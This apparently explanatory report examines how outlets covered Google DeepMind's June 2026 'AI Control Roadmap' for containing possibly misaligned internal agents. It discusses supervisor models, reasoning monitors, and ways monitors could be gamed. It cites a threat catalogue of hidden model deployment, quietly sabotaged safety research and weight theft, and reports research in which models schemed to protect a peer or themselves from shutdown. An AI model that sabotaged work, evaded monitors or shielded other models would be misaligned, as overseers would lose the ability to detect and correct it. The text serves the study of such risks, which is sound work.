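# How the press and industry received Google DeepMind's June 2026 plan for rogue AI agents

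## What Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and how the story spread

On 18 June 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a plan for protecting Google against the AI agents that work inside the company. The plan's premise is that a highly capable agent might not share Google's goals, so Google needs ways to limit the damage if training has failed. Outlets in at least five countries covered the plan within a week. Some framed it as a story about rogue machines, some as ordinary computer security, and some as a company's admission that its technology is dangerous.

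### Agents, alignment and insiders

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or changing files, with little human direction. A chatbot, by contrast, stops after answering a question. Google DeepMind, describing its research system Co-Scientist, explains that an agent receives a goal and the tools to pursue it, plans the steps, runs several processes in parallel and corrects errors as it goes. A coding agent asked to fix a faulty program may read the files, change them, run the tests and try again before any person looks at the result.

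Alignment means training an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. This training can fall short, and *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that DeepMind acknowledges nobody may ever fully solve the problem. An agent can be misaligned without anything like malice, for example if it deletes a folder because that is the quickest way to "tidy up", when its user wanted something else. Misalignment also includes the far more worrying case of an agent that pursues a goal of its own and conceals it.

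An insider threat is a danger from someone who already has legitimate access, such as a disloyal employee. Locks, passwords and firewalls are mostly designed to keep outsiders out, so they don't stop a clerk with a valid login. Security departments therefore restrict what each employee can reach, record what people do and look for unusual behaviour. An agent working inside a company is in much the same position as the clerk, because it needs access to files and systems to do its job. That access can lead to harm whether the agent has misread an instruction, followed an attacker's hidden one or pursued some aim of its own. A company can therefore use the same methods without believing that its software is malicious. Kahn points to an obvious limit of the comparison, which is that an agent could act far faster and on a far larger scale than any single employee.

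### Three publications on one day

DeepMind released a blog post, a technical report and a paper for policymakers. The blog post, Shah and Flynn's *Securing the future of AI agents* (2026), is written for general readers and the technology industry. Rohin Shah leads DeepMind's work on safety and alignment, and John "Four" Flynn is its vice president of security and privacy. The plan combines their two fields. They open with productivity, writing that AI agents could create $2.9 trillion in economic value in the United States by 2030. eWeek's *Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents* (2026) attributes that figure to the consultancy McKinsey, whose estimate includes robots and depends on organisations redesigning how they work.

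The technical report, "AI Control Roadmap" (hereafter the roadmap), has seven authors, with Mary Phuong listed first. It is written for people who build and secure AI systems, and Kahn says Google published it partly to help other AI laboratories. Kahn gives its length as 35 pages, while Rowe (2026), in *New Google Framework Dubs AI Agents as ‘Potential Insider Threats’*, gives it as 36. The label "v0.1" marks it as an early draft. DeepMind hopes to incorporate a mature version into its Frontier Safety Framework, its broader policy on severe risks from advanced models.

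"Three Layers of Agent Security" is written for policymakers and covers much more than the roadmap. Its three layers are the security of individual agents, the security of systems in which many agents interact, and the resilience of the wider ecosystem, where the aim is to strengthen the people who defend computer networks. In promoting this wider agenda, DeepMind warned on X of a "narrow window" for settling security protocols before multi-agent systems spread around the world, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*. That warning is about agents everywhere and should not be read into the roadmap, which deals with Google's own agents.

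Shah and Flynn write in their summary of the roadmap that alignment remains "a primary defense", on top of conventional precautions such as running software in an isolated environment. System-level safeguards outside the model, such as access limits and monitoring, are meant to limit harm if alignment fails. Supervisor models, which are trusted AI systems, review what a working agent does and can block harmful actions. The safeguards tighten as models grow more capable, on two separate scales. There are four levels of detection for models that get better at escaping notice, and three levels of prevention and response for models that could do more damage. A review after the event may be enough for a minor, reversible action, but Google would have to block something like a major cyberattack before it happened. DeepMind evaluates the system by how much activity it monitors, what share of misaligned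 behaviour it catches and how quickly it responds. A prototype has already reviewed a million coding tasks.

### The driving instructor and the catalogue of attacks

Shah and Flynn explain this by comparing Google to a driving instructor with a second set of controls, who trusts the learner but can steer or brake at once if something goes wrong. They write that Google likewise grants agents permissions based on verified behaviour, so that trust builds in steps. The comparison is mild, since a learner makes mistakes in plain view and presumably wants to pass the test. Two paragraphs later, they compare an untrusted agent to "a potential rogue employee who already has access to the office", which suggests concealment and bad intent. DeepMind's post therefore gave journalists one comparison for an agent that blunders and another for an agent that works against the company.

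For its list of threats DeepMind drew on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation that often works for federal agencies, maintains the catalogue. Security teams use it to break an attack down into tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are the ways of achieving them. A team can then go through the entries and check whether it would notice or stop each one. DeepMind's counterpart for AI is TRAIT&R, short for Taxonomy of Rogue AI Tactics and Routines. Kahn gives its three categories:

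- loss of control, for example a hidden deployment of a model that nobody monitors;
- work sabotage, for example an agent quietly degrading safety research;
- direct harm, for example the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the destruction of critical assets.

ATT&CK draws on real-world observations of attackers, according to Shah and Flynn, whereas DeepMind's researchers built their catalogue around a "hypothetical AI adversary", a phrase from the roadmap that appears in PYMNTS's *Google Devises Battle Plan to Combat Rogue AI Agents*. The Stack, a trade publication for IT managers, also notes that much of the roadmap relies on forecasts of what future AI will be able to do. Borrowing ATT&CK's format may therefore make the threats look better documented than they are. DeepMind also gave its catalogue an acronym that sounds like "traitor", so some of the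 language of betrayal in the coverage began with the company.

### What the plan covers and what it supposes

The roadmap applies to agents deployed within Google, as Shah and Flynn say in their second paragraph. eWeek, writing for companies that buy software, noted that it "is not a Gemini product launch". Gemini is Google's family of AI models. Shah and Flynn also suggest that the roadmap could serve as an example for the industry.

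The plan also starts from a hypothetical, with Shah and Flynn asking "what if" a highly capable agent isn't aligned with the company's goals and acts in unexpected ways. They do not say that Google has found such an agent. Security planners often prepare for threats they haven't found, and a bank can prepare for theft by its own staff without accusing anyone. According to eWeek, DeepMind says current models have not shown the kind of strategic misalignment the plan assumes.

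The post's subtitle blurs this distinction. It describes Google as securing its systems against "increasingly capable and imperfectly aligned AI", and "imperfectly aligned" sounds like a description of current AI. The subtitle probably means that today's agents sometimes depart from what their users want, while the scheming agent in the threat model remains hypothetical. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an AI incident monitor that separates actual from possible harm. Its AI-generated entry, *Google DeepMind Unveils AI Control Roadmap to Address Risks of Rogue AI*, labels the story a hazard, meaning a plausible future harm, because no actual harm had occurred.

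### From two interviews to a week of headlines

Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, published his story at 9 a.m. New York time on the day DeepMind released its plan. The article included interviews with Shah and Flynn, so DeepMind had probably briefed Fortune in advance. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) appeared the same day and included its own interview with Shah and an outside critic, the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song. Much of the later coverage drew on DeepMind's documents or these two articles.

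The story also spread quickly to other languages. The Brazilian financial site InfoMoney ran Fortune's article in Portuguese on 18 June, as Kahn's *Google cria plano para se defender de sua própria IA* (2026). The Russian technology site 3DNews followed on 19 June. On 22 June the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita published *Sabotaż botów to realny scenariusz. Google ma plan obrony przed zbuntowaną AI* (2026), which combines the roadmap with a different DeepMind report, "From AGI to ASI", on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence. In the United States, the financial news site TheStreet produced a version that the Miami Herald published on 21 June as *Google DeepMind prepares for risk of AI agents going rogue* (2026). The latest article in the table is Montti's *Google DeepMind Admits Large-Scale AI Agent Deployment Is Unsafe Today* (2026), in Search Engine Journal.

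| Date (2026) | Outlet | Country | Main readers | Headline | Apparent source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Fortune, Kahn | US | Business | "Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents" | **Interviews with Shah and Flynn**; DeepMind's documents |
| 18 June | Axios | US | Business and policy | "Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents" | **Interview with Shah**; comment from Song |
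| About 18 June | The Decoder | Germany | People who follow AI | "Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees with office keys" | DeepMind's post |
| 18 June | eWeek | US | Corporate IT buyers | "Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents" | DeepMind's documents |
| 18 June | InfoMoney, Kahn | Brazil | Investors | In translation: Google creates a plan to defend itself from its own AI in case it decides to "rebel" | Fortune's article, with credit |
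| 19 June | 3DNews | Russia | Technology enthusiasts | In Russian | – |
| 21 June | Miami Herald, from TheStreet | US | General readers and investors | "Google DeepMind prepares for risk of AI agents going rogue" | Axios and Fortune, with credit |
| 22 June | Tech.co, Rowe | US and UK | Businesses choosing technology | "New Google Framework Dubs AI Agents as 'Potential Insider Threats'" | DeepMind's post and roadmap |
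| 22 June | Rzeczpospolita | Poland | Newspaper readers | In translation: Bot sabotage is a realistic scenario. Google has a plan of defence against rebellious AI | Two DeepMind reports |
| 24 June | Search Engine Journal, Montti | US | Search marketers | "Google DeepMind Admits Large-Scale AI Agent Deployment Is Unsafe Today" | Remarks by a DeepMind scientist |

Montti's article may be about a different story. Its summary covers a DeepMind scientist's remarks about agents on the web, and neither the summary nor the headline mentions the roadmap.

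Much of the story's framing came from its headlines. Most of the early English ones used "rogue", a word that occurs only once in Shah and Flynn's post, where it describes an employee. The driving instructor comparison was less widely used. The Decoder and PYMNTS repeated it, while Kahn, Axios, eWeek and Rowe left it out. InfoMoney's headline went further than Fortune's, turning Kahn's "rogue" agents into an AI that might *decide* to rebel, though InfoMoney did put the verb in quotation marks.

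Outlets also introduced smaller changes as they rewrote one another's stories. Flynn had told Fortune that automation makes it hard to say whom an agent is working for, so permissions tied to an employee's role may stop working. TheStreet turned this into an argument about the limits of relying on alignment. Axios had summarized the safeguards as a progression from evaluating agents' actions to monitoring them and then to restricting or shutting agents down. TheStreet presented that summary as the framework's own three stages, although DeepMind's scheme has two scales with seven levels in total.

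Security Boulevard's *Google DeepMind Treats Advanced AI as ‘Insider Threats’ in New Cybersecurity Roadmap* (2026) reads like a firsthand account but is secondhand. It quotes Shah by combining a sentence from the Axios interview with one from the Fortune interview, without mentioning either outlet. It also presents Song's general warning about AI systems monitoring one another, which Axios had paraphrased, as a direct quotation. The article attributes the scepticism to "independent experts" but names only Song.

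## The plan as a defence against rogue AI: Fortune and 3DNews

Kahn's article in Fortune probably did more than any other to present the roadmap as a defence against rogue AI. Its headline was "Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents". A reader could easily take "its own rogue AI agents" to mean that Google already has some. Axios avoided this by writing that DeepMind "prepares for" them. Kahn's text doesn't support that reading either, and his first sentence refers to a "potential threat".

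### HAL 9000

Fortune ran a still from Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) under the headline of Kahn's article. In the film, HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, turns on its crew. The caption describes HAL as perhaps the most famous rogue AI in science fiction and presents DeepMind's plan as a way to stop "real-life HALs from wreaking havoc within the company".

HAL is a much better comparison than an army of robots would have been, because the plan is about trusted software that misuses its position. HAL is an insider that the crew depend on to run the ship, and it deceives them before using the access it already has to harm them.

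Still, HAL is a single character with a calm voice and a will of its own, and it kills people, whereas the agents whose work DeepMind has reviewed so far write code. None of the examples of harm in Kahn's article involves a death. They concern risks to Google's research, models and computer systems. A reader who relied on the picture would expect something more dramatic than what Shah described to Fortune, which is closer to an agent handing in a misleading test result.

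### What Shah and Flynn told Fortune

Shah explained the plan to Kahn by saying that security teams already deal with "internal employees who might be malicious", and that DeepMind can apply their methods in a new setting. But he cautioned that "AI is systematically different from humans". Kahn illustrates the difference partly with Flynn's argument that permissions designed for employees may not suit agents.

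DeepMind proposes about 15 kinds of safeguard, by Kahn's count. The simplest are activity logs that people can check at the time or later. Others use a trusted AI model to read the reasoning that an agent writes out as it works. Researchers have found that this written reasoning isn't always a faithful record, so DeepMind also proposes looking for signs of deception in the agent's internal activity. The company compares this to reading a person's thoughts or emotions from a brain scan.

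In the remarks that Kahn printed, Shah spent more time on work sabotage than on the other two kinds of harm in DeepMind's catalogue, loss of control and direct harm. An agent could sabotage work without breaking anything, by presenting flawed results, hiding the flaws and leaving its users to "come to incorrect conclusions". Kahn notes that DeepMind's researchers count this among the hardest harms to detect. It is also the hardest to identify as rogue behaviour. Theft of a model's weights would leave much less doubt, whereas a report with a concealed flaw may look just like one whose author missed the flaw.

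Flynn said the company was "pretty far underway" with the roadmap and that some of it was already in production. He named access control, detection and the monitoring of agents' written reasoning. Fortune wrote in a caption that DeepMind "is preparing" a plan, but by Flynn's account Google had already carried out part of the plan when it published it.

Kahn's article doesn't break down the 15 or so safeguards to show how far along "pretty far" is, and DeepMind's post only partly fills the gap. Shah and Flynn call the system that has reviewed a million coding tasks an "internal prototype", and it reviews them after the event. They credit that research with helping to build a live monitor for one agent, Gemini Spark, which lets Google respond at once to problems such as accidental data deletion. They say Google will "potentially" need to inspect a model's inner workings in future, once written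 reasoning is no longer enough, and Flynn's list of what was in place leaves this out. It is the part of the plan that sounds most like science fiction, and Google has the least claim to have finished it.

### The case for calling the agents rogue

DeepMind drew up a list of hostile acts to defend against, rather than common accidents, which is a good argument for Kahn's emphasis. A clumsy agent might delete the wrong folder, but it is much harder to see how one would set up a hidden deployment of a model, or quietly degrade safety research and keep its users from noticing. An agent would have to do those things more or less on purpose, or at the direction of someone who intended them.

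The design of the safeguards also supports this reading. One of the roadmap's two scales rises with a model's ability to escape detection, so Google is planning for a model that adjusts its behaviour because it is monitored. An agent that has merely misunderstood its instructions may make mistakes that go unnoticed, but it has no reason to avoid being watched. Good logs and reliable backups could be enough to deal with such mistakes.

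DeepMind itself uses the word "rogue" in the full name of its catalogue, so Kahn did not have to borrow it from films. The roadmap is new in that a leading AI company is building defences against its own product on the assumption that the product may be working against it. An article that described the roadmap as routine software maintenance would have missed this.

This reading gives too much weight to the rogue agent. DeepMind designed the plan for that case, but the monitoring had so far mostly dealt with smaller problems. Kahn does report that most flagged events did not come from hostile intent, but only well down the article, long after the reference to HAL.

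### Did Google turn away from alignment?

Kahn's central claim is that the plan "involves a pivot away from the AI safety community's typical focus" on alignment. He is comparing the plan with the field's usual focus, not with DeepMind's earlier work, and in the next sentence he adds that Google still regards alignment as "one key safety component". But a company that pivots usually gives up one line of business for another, so a reader in a hurry will probably conclude that Google has given up on alignment.

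Three different claims are easy to confuse: that Google has abandoned alignment, that it considers alignment insufficient by itself, and that nobody may ever fully solve it.

No source supports the claim that DeepMind is retreating from alignment. Shah and Flynn call alignment "a primary defense", describe the new safeguards as "an additional layer of security", and write that the approach "goes beyond" alignment. Shah made the same point to Fortune: "If the first line of defense—alignment—fails, how can we mitigate harm anyway?" Shah also runs a team with "alignment" in its name, which makes a retreat seem unlikely.

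The second claim is widely supported. DeepMind's post twice uses the phrase "even if alignment is imperfect" to explain the extra layer. The Decoder put the point better than Fortune did, writing that DeepMind planned for the worst case "rather than assuming alignment always works". This wording describes a refusal to rely on a single defence, without implying a pivot.

The third claim is plausible but has weaker evidence behind it. Kahn attributes it to the roadmap but paraphrases rather than quotes, and in their own post Shah and Flynn go no further than "imperfect", which could describe a temporary state. If alignment is merely unfinished, Google might one day be able to remove the second layer of safeguards, but it will need that layer permanently if nobody can ever fully solve alignment or confirm that they have. Even then, the first claim would not follow. Doctors still treat diseases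 they may never eradicate, and an agent that is aligned nearly all the time leaves the monitors with far less to catch.

Another reason to doubt that Google could pivot away from alignment, even if it wanted to, is that the roadmap depends on supervisor models that DeepMind needs grounds to trust. Kahn mentions one ground, that a supervisor can be less sophisticated than the agent it watches. A weaker model is presumably less able to deceive anyone. But it still has to do what its developers intend when it reads an agent's work and reports what it finds, and that is alignment by the ordinary definition.

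The idea was also less new than "pivot" implies. Fortune (2025) itself reported in April of that year on a DeepMind paper about the risks of human-level AI. According to Fortune, the researchers criticised OpenAI for focusing too heavily on alignment research and Anthropic for giving comparatively little attention to training, oversight and security protocols. DeepMind was therefore arguing for more than alignment at least fourteen months before the roadmap.

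Researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit organisation in California, set out the approach known as AI control in 2023. They asked how a developer could use a model safely even if the model were trying to subvert the safeguards. The roadmap takes its name from this approach. Two of the researchers, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, appear in the acknowledgements of Shah and Flynn's post. By June 2026 AI control was a recognised part of AI safety research, so DeepMind was joining work that some of the "AI safety community" had been pursuing for years.

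Kahn's claim is fair only as a description of a change in emphasis. Alignment research is mostly about how to produce a model with the right goals, while the roadmap covers what Google should do if it has failed to produce one. This difference was worth pointing out to Fortune's readers, many of whom would know AI safety only as the alignment problem, but "adds to" would have described it more accurately than "pivot away".

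The stronger wording also appeared in Security Boulevard, which called the roadmap "a departure from the AI safety community's traditional, exclusive focus" on alignment. Kahn had written "typical". "Exclusive" is wrong, given the work on control and DeepMind's own earlier paper, and it makes the roadmap look like a bigger break than Kahn's wording did.

### From "what if" to "will"

Fortune also changed the article's page description, a short text that search engines and social networks may show beneath the headline. In an early version of the article, Kahn's *Google DeepMind unveils a plan to protect itself* (2026), this text describes the plan as one that "assumes some AI agents will go rogue".

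DeepMind did use the word "assumption", but Shah and Flynn phrased theirs as the "what if" question, and elsewhere they write of treating agents as "potentially misaligned". Fortune describes the assumption without mentioning that they posed it as a question.

To "assume" something can mean to plan for it without believing it, as a fire officer planning an evacuation assumes that the main staircase is blocked. In everyday speech, the word usually means to expect something. "Assumes some AI agents will go rogue" is easily read in the everyday sense, and "some" makes it sound as if Google had estimated how many of its agents would go rogue. DeepMind's post contains no such estimate.

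The description is harsher than the article it introduces. Kahn writes of "potential rogue insiders" and "potential adversarial behavior", which is close to DeepMind's own wording. Reporters often don't write these descriptions, so Kahn may not have written this one. Other outlets also presented rogue behaviour as a possibility. Axios wrote of agents that "might not behave as intended", and the version in the Miami Herald presented the roadmap as preparation for a future risk.

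Fortune's editors later corrected the grammar of the HAL caption and a misspelling in the name of Shah's team. In the "pivot away" sentence, they changed only the spelling of DeepMind's name.

### The story in other languages

InfoMoney published its Portuguese version less than seven hours after Fortune's article. In Russia, 3DNews ran a report by Pavel Kotov the next day. On 22 June a Taiwanese business news service ran a short report compiled from foreign coverage, *防範強大AI風險 Google DeepMind揭示控制路線圖* (林, 2026), roughly "Guarding against the risks of powerful AI, Google DeepMind reveals control roadmap". The Israeli news site ynet followed on 25 June with *לא מד"ב* (קאהאן, 2026), or "Not science fiction".

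The table sets their wording beside the English originals. Phrases from the Portuguese, Chinese and Hebrew are in translation.

| Source | Will agents misbehave? | What happens to alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and Flynn | "What if" an agent isn't aligned? | "A primary defense", with a layer added |
| Kahn, article text | Agents are "potential rogue insiders" | "A pivot away" from the usual focus, though still a "key safety component" |
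| Kahn, page description | Some "will go rogue" | AI safety "has focused on" it |
| Kahn, InfoMoney | Headline: in case the AI decides to "rebel". Subtitle: some agents may get out of control | For years research concentrated on it; now the plan starts from a different assumption |
| 林, Taiwan | There are potential risks to guard against | System-level safeguards are needed in addition to it |
| קאהאן, ynet | Headline: the day AI will not obey. Description: in case agents stray from their goal | Google adds outside supervision instead of relying only on "educating" the model |

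InfoMoney gave Brazilian readers a milder account of the danger than Fortune did, but a stronger account of the shift on alignment. Its headline is about what Google will do *in case* the AI rebels, which is more cautious than Fortune's "its own rogue AI agents". The subtitle closely resembles Fortune's page description but changes "will" to *podem* ("may"), restoring some of the doubt that Fortune had removed. It also sharpens the contrast over alignment by setting "for years" against "now".

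InfoMoney's headline puts "rebel" in quotation marks but not *resolva*, "decides", and that verb is misleading. To rebel, someone has to accept an authority and then reject it, but a misaligned agent may never have been loyal. Its training may have given it the wrong goal from the start, or a goal that matches what its developers want in every situation they tested but in few others. The agent need never decide to rebel, so a company that waited for such a decision would be watching for the wrong thing.

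The Hebrew article's headline also differs from the text beneath it. "The day AI will not obey" presents disobedience as certain, and "Not science fiction" makes clear that this is meant literally. The description underneath is conditional, and it is more accurate than Fortune's on alignment, because "instead of relying only on" shows that Google still relies partly on training. It calls that training "educating", in quotation marks, which makes the model sound more like a child than a spy. The writer also mentions that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing for unexpected behaviour by their most advanced systems, so Israeli readers learned at the outset that Google was not alone.

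Lin's report from Taiwan traces the roadmap to computer security, where people have long known that even a trusted system can suffer an intrusion, and describes no rogue AI or rebellion. This is calmer than Fortune's version, but it changes the threat, because an intrusion comes from an outsider and the agent that DeepMind's researchers imagined may not need one. Lin also describes a different shift from Kahn's, in which AI safety moves from abstract philosophy towards practical information security. As evidence, Lin says that Dean Ball had taken a job leading a team on the future of AI policy, which is an odd example of a move towards practical security when the roadmap itself would have been a better one.

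## The plan as ordinary computer security: Tech.co, Axios and the trade press

Adam Rowe's article in Tech.co, published on 22 June, treats the roadmap as ordinary computer security. Rowe mentions *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* and acknowledges that DeepMind's measures might seem to confirm fears of a robot uprising, but he writes that the plan is "actually a more mundane response". He sees it this way because he considers the roadmap "essentially" zero trust, a security principle under which a company trusts no user or program by default and checks each request for access.

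Government agencies had already taken much the same view of agents. In May, CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies published guidance telling organisations to manage the risks of agents within their existing security frameworks, limit what agents can reach and build defences in layers. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies saw no need for a separate discipline, even though their list of risks includes misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour. By June, a security department could therefore treat a deceptive agent as an ordinary security risk. Rowe was right to place the roadmap in this tradition, though what security staff consider routine can still alarm other people.

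### One checkpoint or many

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a widely used account of zero trust from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains the idea with an airport. Passengers go through one security check and then mix with staff and aircrew in the terminal, where everyone counts as trusted. An old-fashioned company network is similar, since anyone who has logged in can reach a great deal without further checks. Zero trust moves the checks as close as possible to whatever needs protecting. An airport run on this principle would check people at every door, even if they had already passed a check at another.

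Suppose a company asks an agent to correct an error in its payroll program. Under zero trust, the agent can open the program's files because the task requires it. If the agent then requests employees' bank details, the system checks that request separately and denies it, even if the agent has done nothing wrong so far.

Much of DeepMind's plan fits this description. Rose and colleagues advise companies to plan as if an attacker were already inside the network, a working assumption similar to DeepMind's "what if". TheStreet made this connection in the Miami Herald without using the term, comparing the roadmap with the security habit of assuming a breach is possible. Rose and colleagues also recognize that software may ask for access, so an agent needs no special category.

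Rowe's own explanation of zero trust is less accurate. He writes that it means "never actually trusting AI agents to be fully autonomous". Zero trust doesn't restrict autonomy as such, and an agent could work alone all week as long as each of its requests passed the check. Shah and Flynn don't use the term in their post, and the driving instructor in their analogy "trusts the student". They call the approach "defense-in-depth". A company that uses it layers several defences so that a single failure isn't fatal, but can still trust its staff.

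### How an agent differs from an employee

Zero trust controls access, so it may not stop insiders from misusing the access they already have. Rose and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a corrupt human resources employee who may still be able to open the employee database. An agent doing research at DeepMind poses the same problem. It needs permission to run experiments and write up the results, so no access check would stop it from writing them up dishonestly. Shah discussed this kind of work sabotage, which may involve no forbidden requests, at length with Fortune.

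Rowe's summary of the roadmap suggests that the plan goes further than zero trust. He lists two "control invariants", or conditions that Google wants to hold at all times. These are an effective response to attempted attacks and reliable detection of "misaligned intent". Zero trust can check whether an agent is allowed access without knowing what it intends. Google also wants to detect intent, so it has supervisor models read an agent's reasoning as well as its requests.

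Permissions are another difficulty. Companies usually set them by role, so a systems administrator can do things that a receptionist can't. Kahn reports that some companies and software vendors now give an agent the same permissions as the employee it works for. Flynn told him that this doesn't work when one agent does the work of several roles or moves between many processes. Flynn wants access to depend on the task, so an agent might be able to open a database for one job but not for another a few minutes later.

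Zero trust allows for such a system in principle, since Rose and colleagues want access decisions to respond to changing circumstances. How to build one for agents was still an open question in 2026, although "mundane" suggests a problem with a known solution. That February, NIST, the agency that wrote the reference work on zero trust, published a discussion paper titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how zero trust principles could apply to agents, and how a company can grant an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. NIST stopped taking comments on 2 April, eleven weeks before DeepMind published the roadmap.

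Speed matters too, as Kahn noted, because an agent could finish copying a set of documents before anyone has read the alert. A company can also run many copies of one model at once. If one copy has a dangerous flaw, the others almost certainly have it too, and so may the supervisor if Google has built it on the same model. An ordinary company doesn't have this problem with its staff, because one clerk's disloyalty is little evidence that the other clerks or the security guards are disloyal.

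### Tech.co's details

Tech.co wrongly says in its subtitle that the roadmap "gives businesses oversight on their AI agents" and a way to stop them. The roadmap covers agents within Google, and DeepMind released documents, not a tool that other businesses could use. Rowe doesn't correct the mistake in his text, because he never says that the agents are Google's own. The mistake matters more in Tech.co than it would in a general newspaper, since many of the site's readers are looking for something to buy or install.

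One version of the article also has a list of key points, where Rowe writes that Google "recommends" that companies with agents monitor them closely. That is more accurate, though Shah and Flynn offer the roadmap only as a possible example and don't tell other companies what to do.

Rowe makes a smaller error when he describes the catalogue of attacks as a list of tactics to use against a hypothetical AI adversary. It lists tactics that the adversary might use against Google. He also writes that the response plan gives "supervisors their next steps", which sounds like guidance for human managers. The supervisors are AI systems, as he explains one bullet point earlier, and they can block an action themselves.

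Rowe outlines the technical report's four parts more completely than most of the coverage does. Rowe gives the report's length as 36 pages and Kahn and Security Boulevard give 35, perhaps because the higher count includes a cover page.

### The security vocabulary in other outlets

Axios had taken a similar line on the day of publication. Its headline used the word "rogue", but its first sentence described DeepMind as "borrowing from cybersecurity". Axios then explained that the framework assumes a misaligned agent "for security-planning purposes", a qualifier that prevents the misunderstanding Fortune's page description invited. eWeek included a similar qualifier and called the threat model "deliberately conservative".

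PYMNTS, which covers payments and commerce, put "battle plan" in its headline but also quoted the researchers' description of their method as a "conservative, worst-case approach". Security staff call a plan "conservative" when it allows for more danger than they expect. A reader who doesn't know this usage could easily mistake "worst-case" for a prediction.

Like Rowe, Security Boulevard used the term zero trust, writing that the limits of alignment call for a "zero-trust, layered defense". The phrase combines two ideas, but only layers appear in DeepMind's post. The article's most useful addition for security professionals was its account of access that changes from task to task. It said that DeepMind "is building" such a system, but Flynn had told Fortune what was "needed" and what he could imagine. He said some access control was already in place, but did not say that Google had anything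 this flexible.

The Stack focused mainly on DeepMind's use of the ATT&CK format. It reported the researchers' argument that the format can extend to AI even though human and AI attackers differ. That argument is reasonable, since a list of an attacker's possible aims and methods is useful whether or not the attacker is a person. The Stack also warned that defence will cost more as models improve.

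Several of these outlets made the same mistake about the plan's scope as Tech.co. Axios presented the safeguards as steps that "companies" can take and infrastructure that "enterprises" might need, and The Stack wrote that the framework "prepares enterprises" for future dangers. Their readers run other companies' computer systems and want advice they can use right away, which helps explain the mistake. eWeek has similar readers but avoided the problem by stating that the plan was internal before drawing lessons for buyers. Unusually, it also cited separate evidence about the threat, a test published in May that found no unprompted scheming by Gemini in a real internal setting.

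PYMNTS looked furthest beyond Google itself, connecting the roadmap with the growth of automated traffic on the web. It cited figures from the internet company Cloudflare that put such traffic at 57.4% of web requests worldwide and 68.6% in North America. It also cited a finding by Human Security, which sells protection against bots, that traffic from AI agents had risen by 7,851% in a year. PYMNTS argued that the old method of finding and blocking machines fails once "the machine is the customer".

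This is a real problem for online shops, but it differs from Google's because a shop has to decide whether to let in a stranger's agent, while Google has to watch agents it has let in on purpose. The Cloudflare figures also cover automated requests of every kind, so they don't measure how many agents are at work or how many misbehave. In both cases, knowing whether a request comes from a person or a machine is no longer enough to decide whether to allow it.

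### Can one AI system supervise another?

Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist, raised the main objection to this confidence in familiar security methods. She told Axios that if a monitoring model doesn't report failures because it is protecting its peer, "the entire oversight architecture breaks". Kahn (2026) had reported in April, in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, on research led by Song in which leading models assigned to assess or manage another model often acted to prevent its shutdown.

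Song's team doesn't know why the models did this. They may have been playing a role or imitating patterns in their training data, for example. DeepMind research published in March had found that earlier cases of models scheming to save *themselves* came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of reaching a goal, and that the behaviour almost vanished without such language. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no language like that, so DeepMind's result doesn't refute hers.

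Neither result shows how Google's supervisors behave in daily use. In Song's research, doing the job faithfully would have led to the other model's shutdown. A supervisor at Google may only have to block one action or send it to a person for review. If the prospect of a shutdown causes the protective behaviour, that behaviour could be much rarer at Google, but this is a guess because nobody has yet found the cause.

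TheStreet warned that two AI systems with similar training could reinforce each other's blind spots, so a supervisor might approve a harmful action because it makes the same mistake as the agent. This seems likelier than one system protecting the other, since it requires only a shared error. The problem is also related to an old concern in computer security. In 2020 Rose and colleagues warned companies that let AI manage their defences that it could mistake attacks for normal activity, or that an attacker could trick it into helping.

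The label "zero trust" hides this difficulty. DeepMind calls its supervisors "trusted" AI systems, and the plan relies on that trust. Rowe's description therefore fits the working agent much better than the system watching it. The Decoder wrote that the monitoring "has an expiration date" because it works only until models learn to game it. Shah and Flynn partly accept this, and their higher levels of detection are meant for that stage.

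DeepMind's plan treats supervision as one layer among several, which partly answers Song's objection. Shah told Axios that "it's always good to have multiple layers of defense", though he was explaining why DeepMind wanted more than alignment, and Axios printed no direct reply from him to Song. Limits on access don't depend on a supervisor's honesty. If a supervisor failed to report an agent that was trying to steal a model's weights, the agent would still need access to them. "Entire" is therefore too strong for harms that limits on access can prevent.

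The answer is much weaker for harms that only a supervisor would notice, such as a misleading research result. Shah and Flynn call monitoring "the backbone of AI control", a large role for one of several layers. If the supervisor misses something or withholds it, the blocking and human review that depend on it are likely to fail too.

Suppose two layers of defence each miss one harmful action in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same actions, one in ten does and the second layer adds nothing. The number of layers therefore means little unless one also knows how often they fail together, which DeepMind's post doesn't address.

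Stronger containment can't fully make up for weak detection either. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argued in December that the ability to detect a loss of control had not kept pace with what AI can do, and that nobody can contain what they can't detect. Verma was writing about AI laboratories in general, but Google's plan is open to the same criticism wherever its other layers act only after a supervisor raises the alarm.

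Google could test for some of this. Shah and Flynn mention safe drills to test the defences, and a drill with planted misbehaviour should expose a supervisor that regularly overlooks misbehaviour by other models. It would reveal less about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to plant, or about a supervisor that acts differently outside a drill. One of DeepMind's three performance measures, the share of misaligned behaviour that its monitors catch, would do most to address Song's concern, but the post gives no figure for it.

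## The plan as an admission of danger: Rzeczpospolita and Search Engine Journal

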